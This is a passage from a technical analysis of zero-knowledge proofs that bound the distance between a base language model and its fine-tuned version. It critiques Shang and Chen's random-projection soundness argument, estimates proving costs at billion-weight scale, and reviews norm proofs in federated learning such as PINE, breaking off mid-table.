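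Shang and Chen also mix up two measures of a matrix. They define the permitted updates by the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, but the projections measure the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller and can be much larger. A 768 × 768 matrix with ε along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a spectral norm of ε and a Frobenius norm of 27.7ε. The policy allows this update, yet an honest prover would have practically no chance of getting all 40 projections under the threshold (own calculation). Their appendix uses the Frobenius norm, as does the rest of this section.

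### The error in the soundness argument

Soundness requires that a long update fail the check, so proving soundness takes a lower bound on the probability that a projection is large. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on that probability. This helps the honest prover, because it means large projections are rare, but it doesn't show that they ever occur.

The appendix nevertheless applies the inequality in the wrong direction. Shang and Chen write that a projection stays within τ with probability at most 2 exp(−τ²/(2‖Δ‖²)), but that expression is an upper bound on the probability that the projection exceeds τ. If their version were right, raising τ would make a projection less likely to stay within it.

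From this step they conclude that an accepted update is no longer than (1 + γ)ε, apart from an error of δ, where 1 + γ = √(ln(2m/δ)/ln(1/δ)). For m = 40 and δ = 0.005, this limit is 1.35ε. Their argument implies that each projection catches an update of this length at least 99% of the time, but the normal approximation gives a chance of only 0.1% per projection and about 4% for all 40 together (own calculation).

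As a counterexample, suppose the fine-tuner changes a single weight by 4ε and leaves the rest alone. Every projection is then exactly 4ε or −4ε, which is below the threshold of 4.40ε, so the update always passes. More projections would not help, because the threshold rises with the number of projections, m. With 1,000 projections it would be 5.08ε (own calculation).

The formula for the number of projections is also wrong. The appendix sets m = ⌈4ε⁻² ln(1/δ)⌉, which depends on the units of the weights. For δ = 0.005 and ε = 3.0, the bound that Shang and colleagues used for GPT-2, it gives 3 projections. Dividing all the weights and the bound by 100 leaves the problem unchanged, but the formula then gives about 23,500 (own calculation). The error probably comes from using ε for two different quantities. In the usual statement of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, ε is the relative accuracy of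 the estimate, which has no units, and the required number of projections does grow as ε⁻² ln(1/δ).

Valid lower limits do exist. Nguyen's lecture slides, *Lattice-Based Zero-Knowledge Proofs (II)*, prove one in a few lines with the same argument that Lyubashevsky and colleagues use to rule out wraparound. But it limits only the largest entry of the hidden vector. A vector with 7 billion entries can have a length about 84,000 times its largest entry (own calculation), so this limit is far too weak for a distance bound.

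For random signs, the average of z⁴ is at most 3L⁴, where L is the length of the update, so the Paley-Zygmund inequality implies that z² exceeds θL² with probability at least (1 − θ)²/3 for any θ between 0 and 1. With 40 projections and a threshold of 4.40ε, any update longer than 7.05ε therefore fails the protocol's check at least 99.5% of the time (own calculation). The protocol does provide a guarantee, but its slack factor is between 4.4 and 7.05 rather than 1.35.

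### The reported detection rate

Shang and colleagues also tested the protocol with m = 40 and δ = 0.005, and report that it rejected 498 of 500 updates of length 1.5ε. This does not fit their own threshold. For an update of that length, 4.40ε is 2.93 standard deviations. A normal variable goes beyond that in either direction with probability 0.00335, so the chance that at least one of 40 projections does so is

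1 − (1 − 0.00335)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.126.

The protocol should therefore catch about 13% of these updates, or 63 out of 500. To catch 99.5%, each projection would have to exceed the threshold with probability 0.124, which requires an update at least about 2.86ε long. These are all our own calculations.

A lower threshold in the test code could explain the result. With a threshold of about 2.28ε, the protocol would reject 99.6% of updates of length 1.5ε, but it would also reject about 60% of honest updates of length ε (own calculation). Alternatively, the test may have scaled the updates by their spectral norm, so that their L2 length was much greater than 1.5ε. In either case, the 498 out of 500 result is not evidence for the protocol as Shang and colleagues describe it.

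Shang and Chen report an even stronger result, that the protocol rejects any update more than ten percent over the bound with an error below 2⁻³⁰. But with δ = 2⁻³⁰ and 40 projections, the threshold would be about 7.1ε. Hoeffding's inequality, applied in the correct direction, then shows that an update of length 1.1ε would have less than a one in ten million chance of being rejected. Adding projections would not be a practical fix, since it would take more than 2¹⁴⁰ of them to make rejection likely (own calculation).

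Shang and Chen suggest setting ε to two to three times the length of a legitimate update, as measured in trial runs, which makes the loose threshold matter more. A change to a single weight could then be 9 to 13 times as long as a typical update and still pass every time (own calculation).

### Adding up the squares

A better test uses all the projections together. The verifier accepts if z₁² + … + zₘ² is at most some limit T. A single changed weight no longer passes the test, because each of its projections has the right square, so the sum gives its length without error.

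With 40 projections and a limit of about 66.8ε², an honest update of length ε fails 0.5% of the time. An update of length 1.5ε fails about 88% of the time, compared with 13% under the original rule. The slack factor for a soundness error of 0.5% drops to 1.8. These figures again assume normally distributed projections (own calculation).

A proved bound takes a few more steps. For x ≥ 0, e⁻ˣ is at most 1 − x + x²/2. Put x = hz²/L², where L is the length of the update and h is any positive number. Since z² averages L² and z⁴ averages at most 3L⁴, the average of e^(−hz²/L²) is at most 1 − h + 3h²/2. The projections are independent, so Markov's inequality gives

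Pr[z₁² + … + zₘ² ≤ T] ≤ e^(hT/L²) · (1 − h + 3h²/2)ᵐ.

This is the lower-tail bound missing from the original argument, and it holds for every vector, however unevenly the fine-tuner spreads the change. For honest updates, a standard argument bounds the upper-tail probability by (u·e^(1−u))^(m/2), where u = T/(mε²).

With 200 projections and T = 273ε², an honest update fails at most 0.5% of the time, by the second formula. An update longer than 1.46ε passes at most 0.5% of the time, by the first formula with h = 0.144 (own calculation). So a detection rate of 99.5% at 1.5ε is achievable with five times as many projections and a different acceptance rule.

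The projections must stay hidden, because revealing one would give the verifier a linear equation in the secret weights. The prover can keep the original protocol's commitments and linear proofs, and replace its range proofs with a single exact proof that the squares of the 200 committed values add up to at most T. This proof uses the same four-squares method as the exact proof, but on 200 entries rather than 7 billion.

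### The constants in lattice proofs

A soundness error of 0.5% is far above the 2⁻¹²⁸ that cryptographers aim for. Gentry, Halevi and Lyubashevsky worked out constants for that level, using 256 projections whose entries are 0 with probability one half and 1 or −1 with probability one quarter each. Each projection multiplies about half the vector's entries by 0, so the sum of squares averages 128L². The probability that it falls below 30L² is about 2⁻¹²⁸, as is the probability that it rises above 337L².

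For honest provers to pass practically every time, the verifier has to set the limit at 337ε². An update can then be √(337/30) ≈ 3.35 times as long as ε before the guarantee applies. LaBRADOR reduces this slack factor to √(128/30) ≈ 2.07 by setting the limit at the average, 128ε². An honest prover whose update has length ε then fails about half the time, but it may ask for new random vectors until it passes. These retries do little harm because each one adds only about 2⁻¹²⁸ to a cheating prover's chance of passing.

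These constants also hold when the prover computes modulo q, if the length the test has to detect is at most q/125. Without that condition, a prover could choose huge entries whose projections wrap around to small numbers. For ε = 3.0 and a fixed-point step of 2⁻²⁴, a field of about 2³⁴ elements meets the condition (own calculation). An exact sum of squares needs a much larger field.

A regulator who wants ε to be the firm limit can lower the threshold. If the verifier accepts only sums up to 30ε², any update longer than ε has at most about a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of passing. Honest updates must then be well below ε to pass reliably: one of length 0.48ε passes about half the time, and one of length ε/3 practically always (own calculation). This threshold would suit a regulator who followed the advice to set ε at three times the length of the usual update, but not one who set it at twice that length.

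Reducing the slack factor requires many more projections. At a soundness error of 2⁻¹²⁸, and if honest provers can retry, a factor of 1.5 requires about 700 projections, a factor of 1.1 about 10,400, and a factor of 1.01 about 900,000 (own calculation, using the normal approximation).

The exact proof has no slack, and it isn't obviously more work. With projections, a prover can add up all its linear claims with random weights and prove the combined claim with one run of the sumcheck protocol. The exact proof also needs one run of sumcheck over a vector of the same length, but the prover doesn't have to compute hundreds of projections first. Projections are most useful where a loose bound is enough, as in the check for wraparound. A developer who already has a polynomial commitment to the weights has little reason to accept a slack factor of 2 when proving the distance itself (own reasoning).

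### Retrying until the proof passes

Shang and colleagues generate the random vectors with the Fiat-Shamir transform, so a cheating prover can retry in private by changing r*. With a soundness error of 0.5%, the prover succeeds after 200 tries on average.

The cheat takes less than 1% as much computation as a very small fine-tuning run (own calculation). For a model with 7 billion weights and 200 projections, each try takes about 1.4 trillion additions, so 200 tries take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. Training the same model on a million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token.

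That assumes the sound version of the test. Under the original rule, an update of length 1.5ε passes 87% of the time. An update of length 5ε passes about once in 190 million attempts if the change is spread over many weights. For a single GPT-2 matrix, that many attempts take fewer than 2 × 10¹⁶ additions, which one modern graphics processor could do in a day (own calculation). The error of 2⁻³⁰ that Shang and Chen mention would also be too large for a published proof, since a cheating prover would need only about a billion tries.

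In a live inspection, the prover gets one attempt. The inspector waits for the commitments, then draws the random vectors and sees the outcome. With a soundness error of 0.5%, a developer who exceeds the limit by more than the slack factor is caught 199 times out of 200. Cheating would be worthwhile only if the gain were at least 199 times the penalty (own calculation). That may be enough of a deterrent for some agreements.

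But the test also fails honest developers up to 0.5% of the time if their updates are at the limit, so an inspectorate could hardly impose a severe penalty after one failure. Allowing a second attempt with new random vectors would lower the honest failure rate to 0.0025% and raise the soundness error to about 1%. The agreement must specify the number of attempts, and the inspector must count them across all the commitments a developer submits. Otherwise, a developer could get unlimited attempts by withdrawing each failed commitment and submitting a new one for the same weights.

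### The verifier's random vectors

Shang and Chen's verifier first reconstructs r₁ to rₘ, each of which has one sign for every weight, so its running time depends on the size of the matrix. They state that it does not, because no step goes through the matrix's entries. With 40 projections per matrix, the 24 GPT-2 matrices need about 2.3 billion signs in total. A model with 7 billion weights would need 280 billion, or 35 GB at one bit per sign (own calculation).

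The verifier cannot leave this step to the prover, who could choose signs that make the entries of its update cancel out in the projection. At the end of a sumcheck proof that zᵢ = ⟨rᵢ, Δ⟩, the verifier needs the value of the polynomial that encodes rᵢ at one random point. If the signs are truly random, that value depends on every one of them. LaBRADOR has the same problem.

Nguyen lists three ways around this problem. The most direct uses a random matrix with a tensor structure. The weights are arranged in a square of about 84,000 rows and columns, with a random sign aᵢ for each row and bⱼ for each column, and the weight at position (i, j) gets the sign aᵢbⱼ. One projection of 7 billion weights then takes about 170,000 random signs, and the polynomial that encodes them splits into a row factor and a column factor that the verifier can evaluate separately (own calculation).

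The square of such a projection still averages the squared length, but it varies more. The average of z⁴ can reach 9L⁴, compared with 3L⁴ for independent signs, so the test needs more projections for the same guarantee. The worst case is an update of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same vector. This is the simplest update LoRA can make, so a designer has to account for it.

Splitting the vector into more factors requires fewer random signs but soon makes the test unreliable. In the extreme case, each of the 33 binary digits of a weight's position has its own pair of signs, 66 in all. If a fine-tuner then added the same small amount to all 2³³ entries, the projection would be a product of 33 sums of two signs each. Any pair of opposite signs makes the product zero, so the projection would be nonzero only with probability 2⁻³³, and the verifier would almost certainly miss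 a change to every weight (own calculation).

Nguyen's second way is to use another protocol to reduce the claim to one about a much shorter vector, then prove that claim with LaBRADOR. The third is to avoid random projections. Klooß and colleagues did this in *RoK, Paper, SISsors* by using inner-product checks to control the norm of the vector as they fold it.

The same group later returned to projections. *RoK and Roll* (Klooß, Lai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a random projection that is efficient for the verifier. Earlier lattice-based succinct proofs grew with the square of the security parameter, which sets how hard forgery is. The paper reports the first such proofs to grow only about in proportion to that parameter, while keeping verification succinct. Its successor, *RoKoko* (Klooss, Lai and colleagues, 2026), has proofs of roughly 200 KB and a prover whose work grows in proportion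 to the length of the vector. *SALSAA* (Kuriyama, Lai and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the norm check on sumcheck. Its prover's work also grows linearly, and its proofs are two to three times smaller than those of the systems it extends.

A regulator who wants fast verification therefore has working alternatives to independent random signs, though these are general lattice systems, not tools for comparing models. Independent signs might still be enough in a live inspection, because an inspectorate with its own computers could generate a few hundred billion of them with modest effort and without access to the weights.

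### Whether succinct proofs need structured updates

Shang and colleagues motivate their approach with a lower-bound argument that fails at several points. In Shang and Chen's version, if the permitted updates have no structure, a non-interactive proof that is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power must be about as long as the model. They conclude that succinct proofs need some structure to exploit, such as a bound on the update's norm, its rank or the number of weights it changes.

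Their unstructured set contains all updates that change at most t of the n weights, where t is a fixed fraction of n. They compare the proof with a communication problem in which Alice and Bob hold n-bit strings x and y that differ in either at most t positions or at least 3t. One party may send the other a single message, and the receiver must then say which case holds. According to Shang and Chen, the length of any such message must be proportional to n. A short proof of fine-tuning would supply a short message, contradicting this bound.

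A short proof does not lead to a short message, because Bob and Alice each have only one of the two vectors. To build the message, Bob would have to run the prover on both vectors and send Alice the proof, but he has only y. Alice would then have to run the verifier, which in this setting also takes both vectors as input, and she has only x.

The theorem itself is also false in the setting Shang and Chen chose. They leave out the commitments and let the verifier see both models, arguing that this only strengthens the result. But the verifier can then count the changed weights without a proof, so an empty message, which has length zero, is complete, sound and perfectly zero-knowledge.

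Even the communication problem is easier than they assume. Suppose the strings differ in either at most 10% or at least 30% of their positions. Alice can pick 100 positions at random and send Bob the positions and her bits there. Bob chooses the second case if at least 20 of her bits differ from his. He is wrong about 1% of the time, and the message's length grows only with the logarithm of n (own calculation). The theorem allows an error probability of up to a third, so this method contradicts the bound that the theorem relies on. Long messages are necessary when the two cases are much closer together.

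The argument also does not separate structured updates from unstructured ones. The supposedly unstructured set contains all updates that change at most t weights, and the paper's class of sparse updates is defined the same way, with k in place of t.

Whether a short proof exists depends mostly on which assumptions the verifier will accept. If the verifier is satisfied with a proof that nobody with realistic computing power can forge, general-purpose systems can prove any condition that a program can check, including an exact L2 bound on an arbitrary update. Shang and Chen acknowledge this, and their own protocols rest on the same kind of assumption, because a commitment whose length doesn't grow with the data can bind only a prover with limited computing power.

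They also put a general-purpose proof of the full model difference at more than 1 GB, against 3.8 MB for their own proof on a model with 7 billion weights. That can't be true of all general-purpose systems, because Shang and colleagues, in their other version, list a 192-byte baseline made with Groth16, a widely used system whose proofs are the same length for any size of computation. The drawbacks of a general-purpose proof are the time and memory the prover needs and, with Groth16, the setup required for each new program.

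## What does a distance proof cost for a model with billions of weights?

Adding up squared differences takes little computation, even inside a proof. Most of the developer's computation goes into committing to the weights, which takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) for a model with 7 billion weights. Nobody appears to have built a complete distance proof at that scale, so estimates must come from a small prototype and from systems that prove what a model computes.

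The developer computes a commitment once for each set of weights and can reuse it in every later proof. Each pair of models then needs its own proof, which is a separate computation. The proof's size determines how much storage and bandwidth it needs, and every verifier spends time checking it.

### Why the commitment takes most of the time

Computing the squared distance without a proof takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition per weight. The sumcheck protocol roughly triples the number of multiplications. In each round, the prover goes through the remaining entries in pairs and does about three field multiplications per pair. Each round halves the number of entries, so the rounds together have about as many pairs as there are weights (own calculation).

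A Pedersen commitment takes more work because each weight becomes an exponent. Even with the usual shortcuts for small exponents, the prover needs at least one elliptic-curve addition per weight, and each addition takes about ten field multiplications.

Liang and colleagues timed both commitments and sumchecks on an A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. Committing took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. For their models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, committing took 138 to 206 seconds in total, while the sumchecks for multiplying by the weight matrices took 4.1 to 6.0 seconds. Those sumchecks prove products rather than the squares in a distance proof, but both kinds require a pass over every entry.

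Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list a faster commitment time for VeriLoRA, a system that proves steps of LoRA fine-tuning. VeriLoRA takes 156 to 554 seconds to commit to the weights of models with 3 to 13 billion weights, or roughly 45 seconds per billion (own calculation). They also timed the later step of opening these commitments, which took about 11.5 seconds for 7 billion weights and 12.4 seconds for 13 billion.

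In their measurements of six provers, commitments did not always dominate the proving time. Committing and opening took as little as 1.6% of it in one system, while committing alone took 56% in another. But most of these systems also prove attention, softmax and other steps that a distance proof doesn't contain, so the commitment should take a larger share of the time in a distance proof.

Hash-based commitments can be much faster, partly because they work with small fields. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of a language model with 32 billion weights on one current GPU. For a text of 16,384 tokens (word fragments), the prover commits to about 600 billion field elements and completes the rest of the proof in 398 seconds. That is about 1.5 billion elements per second, roughly 200 times the rate at which Liang and colleagues commit to weights (own calculation).

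A distance proof would lose part of that advantage. Sable's field has only about 2³¹ elements, so a weight encoded at a scale of 2²⁴ may not fit into a single element. The prover would have to split both weights and their difference into smaller pieces, making about ten elements per weight. At Solberg's rate, 7 billion weights would still take only about 47 seconds (own calculation). But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that it would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs. A developer with secret weights would need masking, which adds work.

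### Range checks

The check against wraparound can take far longer than the commitment if the prover handles each weight with an elliptic-curve range proof. Gao and colleagues compared five such schemes on a small virtual machine, using 16,384 numbers of 64 bits each. The fastest took 25.5 seconds and the slowest took 667. At those rates, 7 billion weights would take between 126 days and nine years (own calculation). Shorter numbers and a GPU would shorten this time considerably, but there are better methods.

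Sable's prover handles about 700 billion table lookups in 398 seconds, so one lookup for each of 7 billion weights would take about 4 seconds (own calculation). These lookups can't all go into one batch, because the lookup argument counts how often each table value occurs, and in a finite field of characteristic p, a count of p equals zero. Solberg therefore limits each batch to 2³⁰ lookups, and 7 billion weights would need seven batches.

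The rough proof with random projections takes even less arithmetic. With 256 projections, the prover does about 1.8 trillion additions for 7 billion weights. Xia and colleagues measured nearly 10 trillion integer instructions per second on an A100, so the additions should take about a second or less, not counting generating the random signs (own calculation). Range checks therefore don't have to take up most of the proving time if the developer avoids proving each range with elliptic curves.

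### The Fine-Tuning Integrity measurements

The only timings for distance proofs between a base model and its fine-tuned version appear to be from Shang et al. In the later of their two papers, they ran the projection protocol with 40 projections on square matrices of different sizes. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, which has 67 million weights, the proof is 67 KB long and takes 78.5 seconds to produce and 0.39 milliseconds to check. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, the proof is the same size and takes 1.2 seconds to produce.

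They also certified a fine-tuned GPT-2, with 124 million weights. The complete proof is 1.7 MB long and takes 6.2 minutes to produce on one processor core and 10.5 milliseconds to check. Only the 24 feed-forward matrices, which hold less than half of the weights, have a distance bound, and their distance proofs account for 1.6 MB and 4.6 minutes of those totals. For the other weights, the policy limits the rank of the change in the attention matrices and the number of changed weights in the token embedding.

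These timings come from a Python prototype that simulates its polynomial commitments, so they leave out much of the cryptography that a real proof would need. The prototype commits to vectors with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose root fixes all the data. A plain Merkle tree allows short proofs of single entries but not of a sum over all the entries, and a projection is such a sum. Hash-based systems such as Sable make short proofs of these sums possible by first encoding the data with an error-correcting code.

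The checking time confirms this. The verifier supposedly checks 40 range proofs and 40 linear proofs in 0.39 milliseconds, or about 5 microseconds each. Gao and colleagues' tests of Bulletproofs, the design the prototype follows for its range proofs, took about 20 milliseconds per number. A better library would be faster, but 5 microseconds is less than a single elliptic-curve multiplication usually takes. Generating the 2.7 billion random signs for the largest matrix in 0.39 milliseconds would also require about 860 GB of random data per second (own calculations).

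The proving times are also somewhat inconsistent. The matrix tests work out to 1.17 microseconds per weight, so the 57 million weights in GPT-2's feed-forward matrices should take 66 seconds. The reported time is 4.6 minutes, about four times that, or 4.9 microseconds per weight (own calculation). Shang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The first version of Shang and Chen's paper reported a much larger test, on a model with 7 billion weights. The proof was 3.8 MB and took 8.2 minutes to produce on an A100 and 310 milliseconds to check. The later version omits this test, and the checking time is inconsistent with the rest of the paper. Individual proofs take 5 to 14 milliseconds to check, so 310 milliseconds is enough for 22 to 62 of them (own calculation), but the paper describes thousands. Batching the checks could help, but Shang and Chen report that all their optimisations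 together make verification only 7.8 times faster.

### The Groth16 baseline

Shang and colleagues compare their protocol with a general-purpose Groth16 proof that adds up the squared differences. For a matrix with about a million entries, they report 42 minutes of proving with Groth16 and 1.2 seconds with their own protocol. For a matrix 16 times as large, they give about 11 hours for Groth16, which is 16 times 42 minutes.

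The 42-minute Groth16 baseline looks slow. Its circuit needs about one multiplication constraint per entry, plus a range check on the total. In a test by Gao and colleagues on a virtual machine with 8 GB of memory, TurboPlonk, a different elliptic-curve system, took 191 seconds to prove that about a million binary digits were each 0 or 1. The baseline took 13 times as long (own calculation), though the comparison is rough because Groth16 does somewhat different work.

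The sumcheck protocol takes far less work than the Groth16 circuit and doesn't rely on the structure of the update, so Shang and colleagues are also wrong to describe the circuit as the best one can do without exploiting that structure. Their reported speed-up of about 2,000 times therefore compares a simulated protocol with a slow version of an unsuitable alternative.

### From 7 billion to a trillion weights

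Proving time grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of weights. The table lists times extrapolated from the measured rates, for a single processor in each case (own calculations).

| Basis of the estimate | 7 billion | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues, matrix tests, one CPU core | 2.3 hours | 23 hours | 13.5 days |
| Shang and colleagues, GPT-2 rate, one CPU core | 9.5 hours | 3.9 days | 56 days |
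| Liang and colleagues, elliptic-curve commitment to one model, one A100 | 14–17 minutes | 2.4–2.8 hours | 34–39 hours |
| Solberg, hash-based proof with ten elements per weight, one current GPU | 47 seconds | 8 minutes | 1.8 hours |

The first two rows reflect the projections more than the cryptography, for the reasons above. The third row is the most reliable because it is based on a measured commitment to weights, though the developer has to add the sumcheck, the range check and the opening. It covers only the updated model, since the base model normally has a commitment already. The last row assumes a design that nobody has built and leaves out the overhead of zero-knowledge, so it only indicates what current hardware could achieve.

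These times are not a serious obstacle, because the work is easy to divide among machines. Different machines can commit to different matrices. For a joint bound on the whole model, each machine can run the sumcheck on its own share of the weights and send three numbers per round to a coordinator, which adds them up. With 1,000 A100s, committing to a trillion weights would take just over two minutes. On one machine, it would cost less than $100 at about $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price that Solberg's figures imply (own calculations).

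Memory needs more planning. Together, two models with a trillion weights each take up 4 TB at two bytes per weight, but their difference alone would take up 32 TB as 256-bit field elements. A prover can avoid storing the full difference by rereading the original weights in each of the first ten rounds and storing only the combined entries after that. By then the trillion entries have shrunk to about a billion, which fit into 31 GB. The rereading adds about ten passes over the weights (own calculation).

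Solberg's prover likewise processes the model layer by layer and recomputes intermediate values instead of storing them. Xia and colleagues found that provers ran out of memory before slow data transfer became the limit. Fine-tuning proofs for a 13-billion-weight model and a text of 2,048 tokens needed 56 GB, so they did not fit on a 40 GB A100 but ran on the 80 GB version. Distance proofs have far fewer intermediate values, so they should reach the memory limit later.

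### Proof size and checking time

If each matrix needs its own proof, the total proof size grows with the number of matrices. A typical language model with 7 billion weights has about 224 large matrices, so at 67 KB each the proofs would add up to 15 MB. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many small sub-networks and can have tens of thousands of matrices. For 50,000 matrices, the proofs would take up 3.4 GB (own calculation).

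A single sumcheck proof for the whole model avoids this. For 7 billion weights, the 33 rounds take up about 3 KB, and the remaining size depends on the commitment:

- With KZG, the openings add a few kilobytes and take milliseconds to check. But KZG needs one public group element per weight, or about 410 GB of parameters for a vector of 2³³ entries. Committing to each matrix separately brings this down to a few gigabytes, because all matrices can share the same parameters (own calculation).
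- Liang and colleagues arrange the weights in a rectangle and commit to each row. The row commitments for 7 billion weights take up about 4 MB (own calculation). Checking took them less than half a second for models with up to 13 billion weights, including all the parts of the computation that they covered.
- Hash-based proofs are larger. Xia and colleagues ran the same transformer block with both kinds of commitment. With hashes the proof grew about sevenfold, to 6.6 MB, but proving took a third less time and checking about 60% less. The hash-based version also used a smaller field, which may explain part of the gain.

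A regulator would probably accept any of these sizes for a proof that it receives once per model. Size matters more when a provider has to send a proof with every answer.

### What faster hardware could change

Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty hardware designs for speeding up proofs. Most accelerate individual operations, and the complete proof often speeds up much less. A GPU system called Chimera makes the sumcheck eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, because the commitment then becomes the bottleneck. Xia and colleagues also made four software changes to zkLLM, an earlier prover for language models, but these only reduced the proving time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

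A distance proof should benefit more, because it spends most of its time on a single operation, the commitment. If the commitment took 95% of the time, making it ten times faster would speed up the whole proof about sevenfold (own calculation). One of the reviewed designs, by Hirner and colleagues, speeds up this step by running a hash-based commitment on a reconfigurable chip with fast memory. They report that it commits up to 264 times faster than software on a CPU. The software takes 463 seconds to commit to a polynomial with 268 million coefficients and prove its value, or about 1.7 microseconds per coefficient (own calculation).

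Such gains may not hold for large models. Only three of the twenty designs had been tested on neural networks, all small convolutional networks for images. The largest elliptic-curve benchmarks in the review had 2²⁴ points, and committing to 7 billion weights requires about 400 times as many (own calculation).

### Proving what a model computes

An inference proof shows that a committed model produced a particular output. It must cover every layer and token, so the computation grows with both the length of the text and the size of the model. For a text of 512 tokens and a model with 13 billion weights, Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds of proving on an A100 for the operations they covered. Committing to that model would take 27 to 31 minutes at their rate (own calculation), so for a single short audit the commitment takes far longer than the proof.

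Proofs for even small models take a long time on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proofs for GPT-2 that took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads for 16 tokens, and proofs for a larger version of GPT-2 that took 526 seconds. Current GPU systems are much faster. Solberg proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and the proof is 135 MiB.

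Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which also keeps the weights secret. According to Solberg, it handles a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion, and produces proofs of about 18.8 MB. On one H100 GPU, it processes about 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 texts, which is about 9 seconds per 1,024-token text (own calculation). According to the figures in *Maverick* (2026), without batching, one such proof takes 58.8 seconds to produce and about 21 seconds to check. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read in the same text.

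Some developers reduce the work by proving only a random sample of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one run of this kind on a model with 70 billion weights. Sampling gives the verifier a weaker guarantee, since a provider who cheats in only a few places may go undetected.

A distance proof doesn't have to be repeated for each prompt and answer because its claim concerns only two commitments and a bound. It stays valid for as long as the developer uses the same weights. Each new fine-tuned version needs a new commitment and a new proof, regardless of how many people use it.

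At Solberg's prices, proving a million replies of 4,096 tokens a day would cost $64,000 a day and keep about 1,070 GPUs busy (own calculation). These proofs would give evidence that the committed model wrote the replies, which a distance proof cannot do. A developer who needs both kinds of proof could use the same commitment to the updated model for each, if the two proof systems are compatible. FlashProve's commitment stays hiding for at most 688,127 batches of proofs, and one distance proof per checkpoint would use very little of that allowance.

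## What have norm proofs achieved in federated learning?

Most tests of proofs that a hidden vector is short come from federated learning. A server sends its current model to many clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update. The server adds the average update to the model and starts the next round. The data stay with the clients, but *Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement (PINE) VDAF* (Chen and Patton, 2024) notes that the updates can still reveal a lot about the data. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not any individual update.

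A server can't spot a sabotaged update if it can't see individual updates. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning with Lattice-Based Hybrid Encryption for Quantum-Resilient Medical AI*, Lansiaux (2026) simulated five hospitals training a model together. Honest updates had a length below 5. In the fourth round, one client began sending random updates with a length of about 16,500, and the model's accuracy fell from 100% to about 23%, close to the accuracy of guessing among the four categories.

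To prevent this, each client can prove that the length (or norm) of its update is at most ε. The update is W* − W₀, the client's trained model minus the shared model, so the proof shows that the two models are within ε of each other. The server already knows W₀, so the client has to commit only to W*.

With such a bound, 50 cheating clients out of 1,000 can move the average by at most 0.05ε in one round. Over 1,000 rounds, they could still move the model by up to 50ε in any direction they choose (own calculation).

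### PINE

In *PINE*, Rothblum, Omri and colleagues (2024) divide the work between two servers and assume that the two do not collude. The protocol has these steps:

1. The client multiplies each entry of its update by 2¹⁵ and rounds it to a whole number. An update of length 1 then has a length of about 2¹⁵. The arithmetic takes place in a field of about 2⁶⁴ elements.
2. The client splits the encoded vector x into two secret shares. It picks a random vector r, sends r to one server and sends x − r to the other. Each share on its own is just random numbers. Each server adds up the shares it receives from all clients, and the two totals together give the sum of the updates.
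3. The client computes the squared length of x in the field and sends shares of its binary digits. The servers check that every digit is 0 or 1, that the digits match the vector they hold, and that the result does not exceed the limit.
4. The client and the servers derive a random vector of −1s, 0s and 1s from a common seed. The client proves that the inner product of this vector with x lies in a fixed interval.
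5. The client repeats the fourth step with new random vectors and must pass a minimum number of these tests.

The servers cannot square x by working separately on their shares, so the client sends a further proof that turns the sum of squares into linear checks, which the servers can do separately. The proof's length grows with the square root of the number of entries.

As in *Armadillo*, the random tests only have to rule out wraparound, so the norm bound stays exact. Once the third step succeeds, the true length is either at most 2¹⁵ or at least about 2³², which is about 131,000 times as long (own calculation). Each test detects a wraparound with probability one half.

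An honest client will sometimes fail a test by chance, and the servers could learn something about its update from that failure. PINE therefore lets a client fail some of the tests and hides which ones. A client that fails too many starts again with a new seed. A cheating client can also try new seeds in private, so Rothblum and colleagues advise setting the soundness error low enough to allow for these extra attempts. Their published overhead figures assume an error of 2⁻⁵⁰, well above the usual 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or less.

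PINE adds little communication for long vectors. Earlier exact methods shared every binary digit of every entry as a separate field element, which added more than 1,500% to the data a client sends. PINE adds 22% for 10,000 entries, 3.18% for 100,000, 0.49% for a million and 0.13% for 10 million. That is about 18 KB for 10,000 entries and about 104 KB for 10 million (own calculation). A simpler variant, which leaks a small, controlled amount of information, adds less than the main protocol up to a million entries, but it adds 12.63% at 10 million, where it needs a larger field.

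In 2022, Talwar, one of PINE's designers, published an approximate protocol that needed almost no extra communication. But even with error rates as high as 1%, it might accept vectors 50 times longer than the limit, so one cheating client could have as much influence as 50 clients at the limit.

Chen and Patton wrote PINE up as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. The last version (Chen and Patton, 2025) is dated 4 February 2025 and expired that August. The IETF lists it as an individual draft with no formal standing. It builds on a more general draft by Barnes and colleagues, which has reached version 20 but is not yet a standard either. That draft specifies two other protocols, Prio3 and Poplar1. Prio3 could enforce an L2 bound, but only by the inefficient digit-by-digit method.

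### Systems with one server

According to *Armadillo*, a single organisation can rarely keep two of its own servers truly separate, and using an outside server adds engineering work and risk. Industry has mostly used one server. With only one, clients must hide their updates from it, using encryption or masks that cancel out in the sum, and prove the bound on the hidden values.

The table uses *Armadillo*'s comparison of four such designs. A round is one exchange of messages between the server and the clients, during which the server must wait for slow clients.

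| System | L2 bound | Rounds per sum | If a client disrupts the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | exact | 4 | the sum goes ahead |
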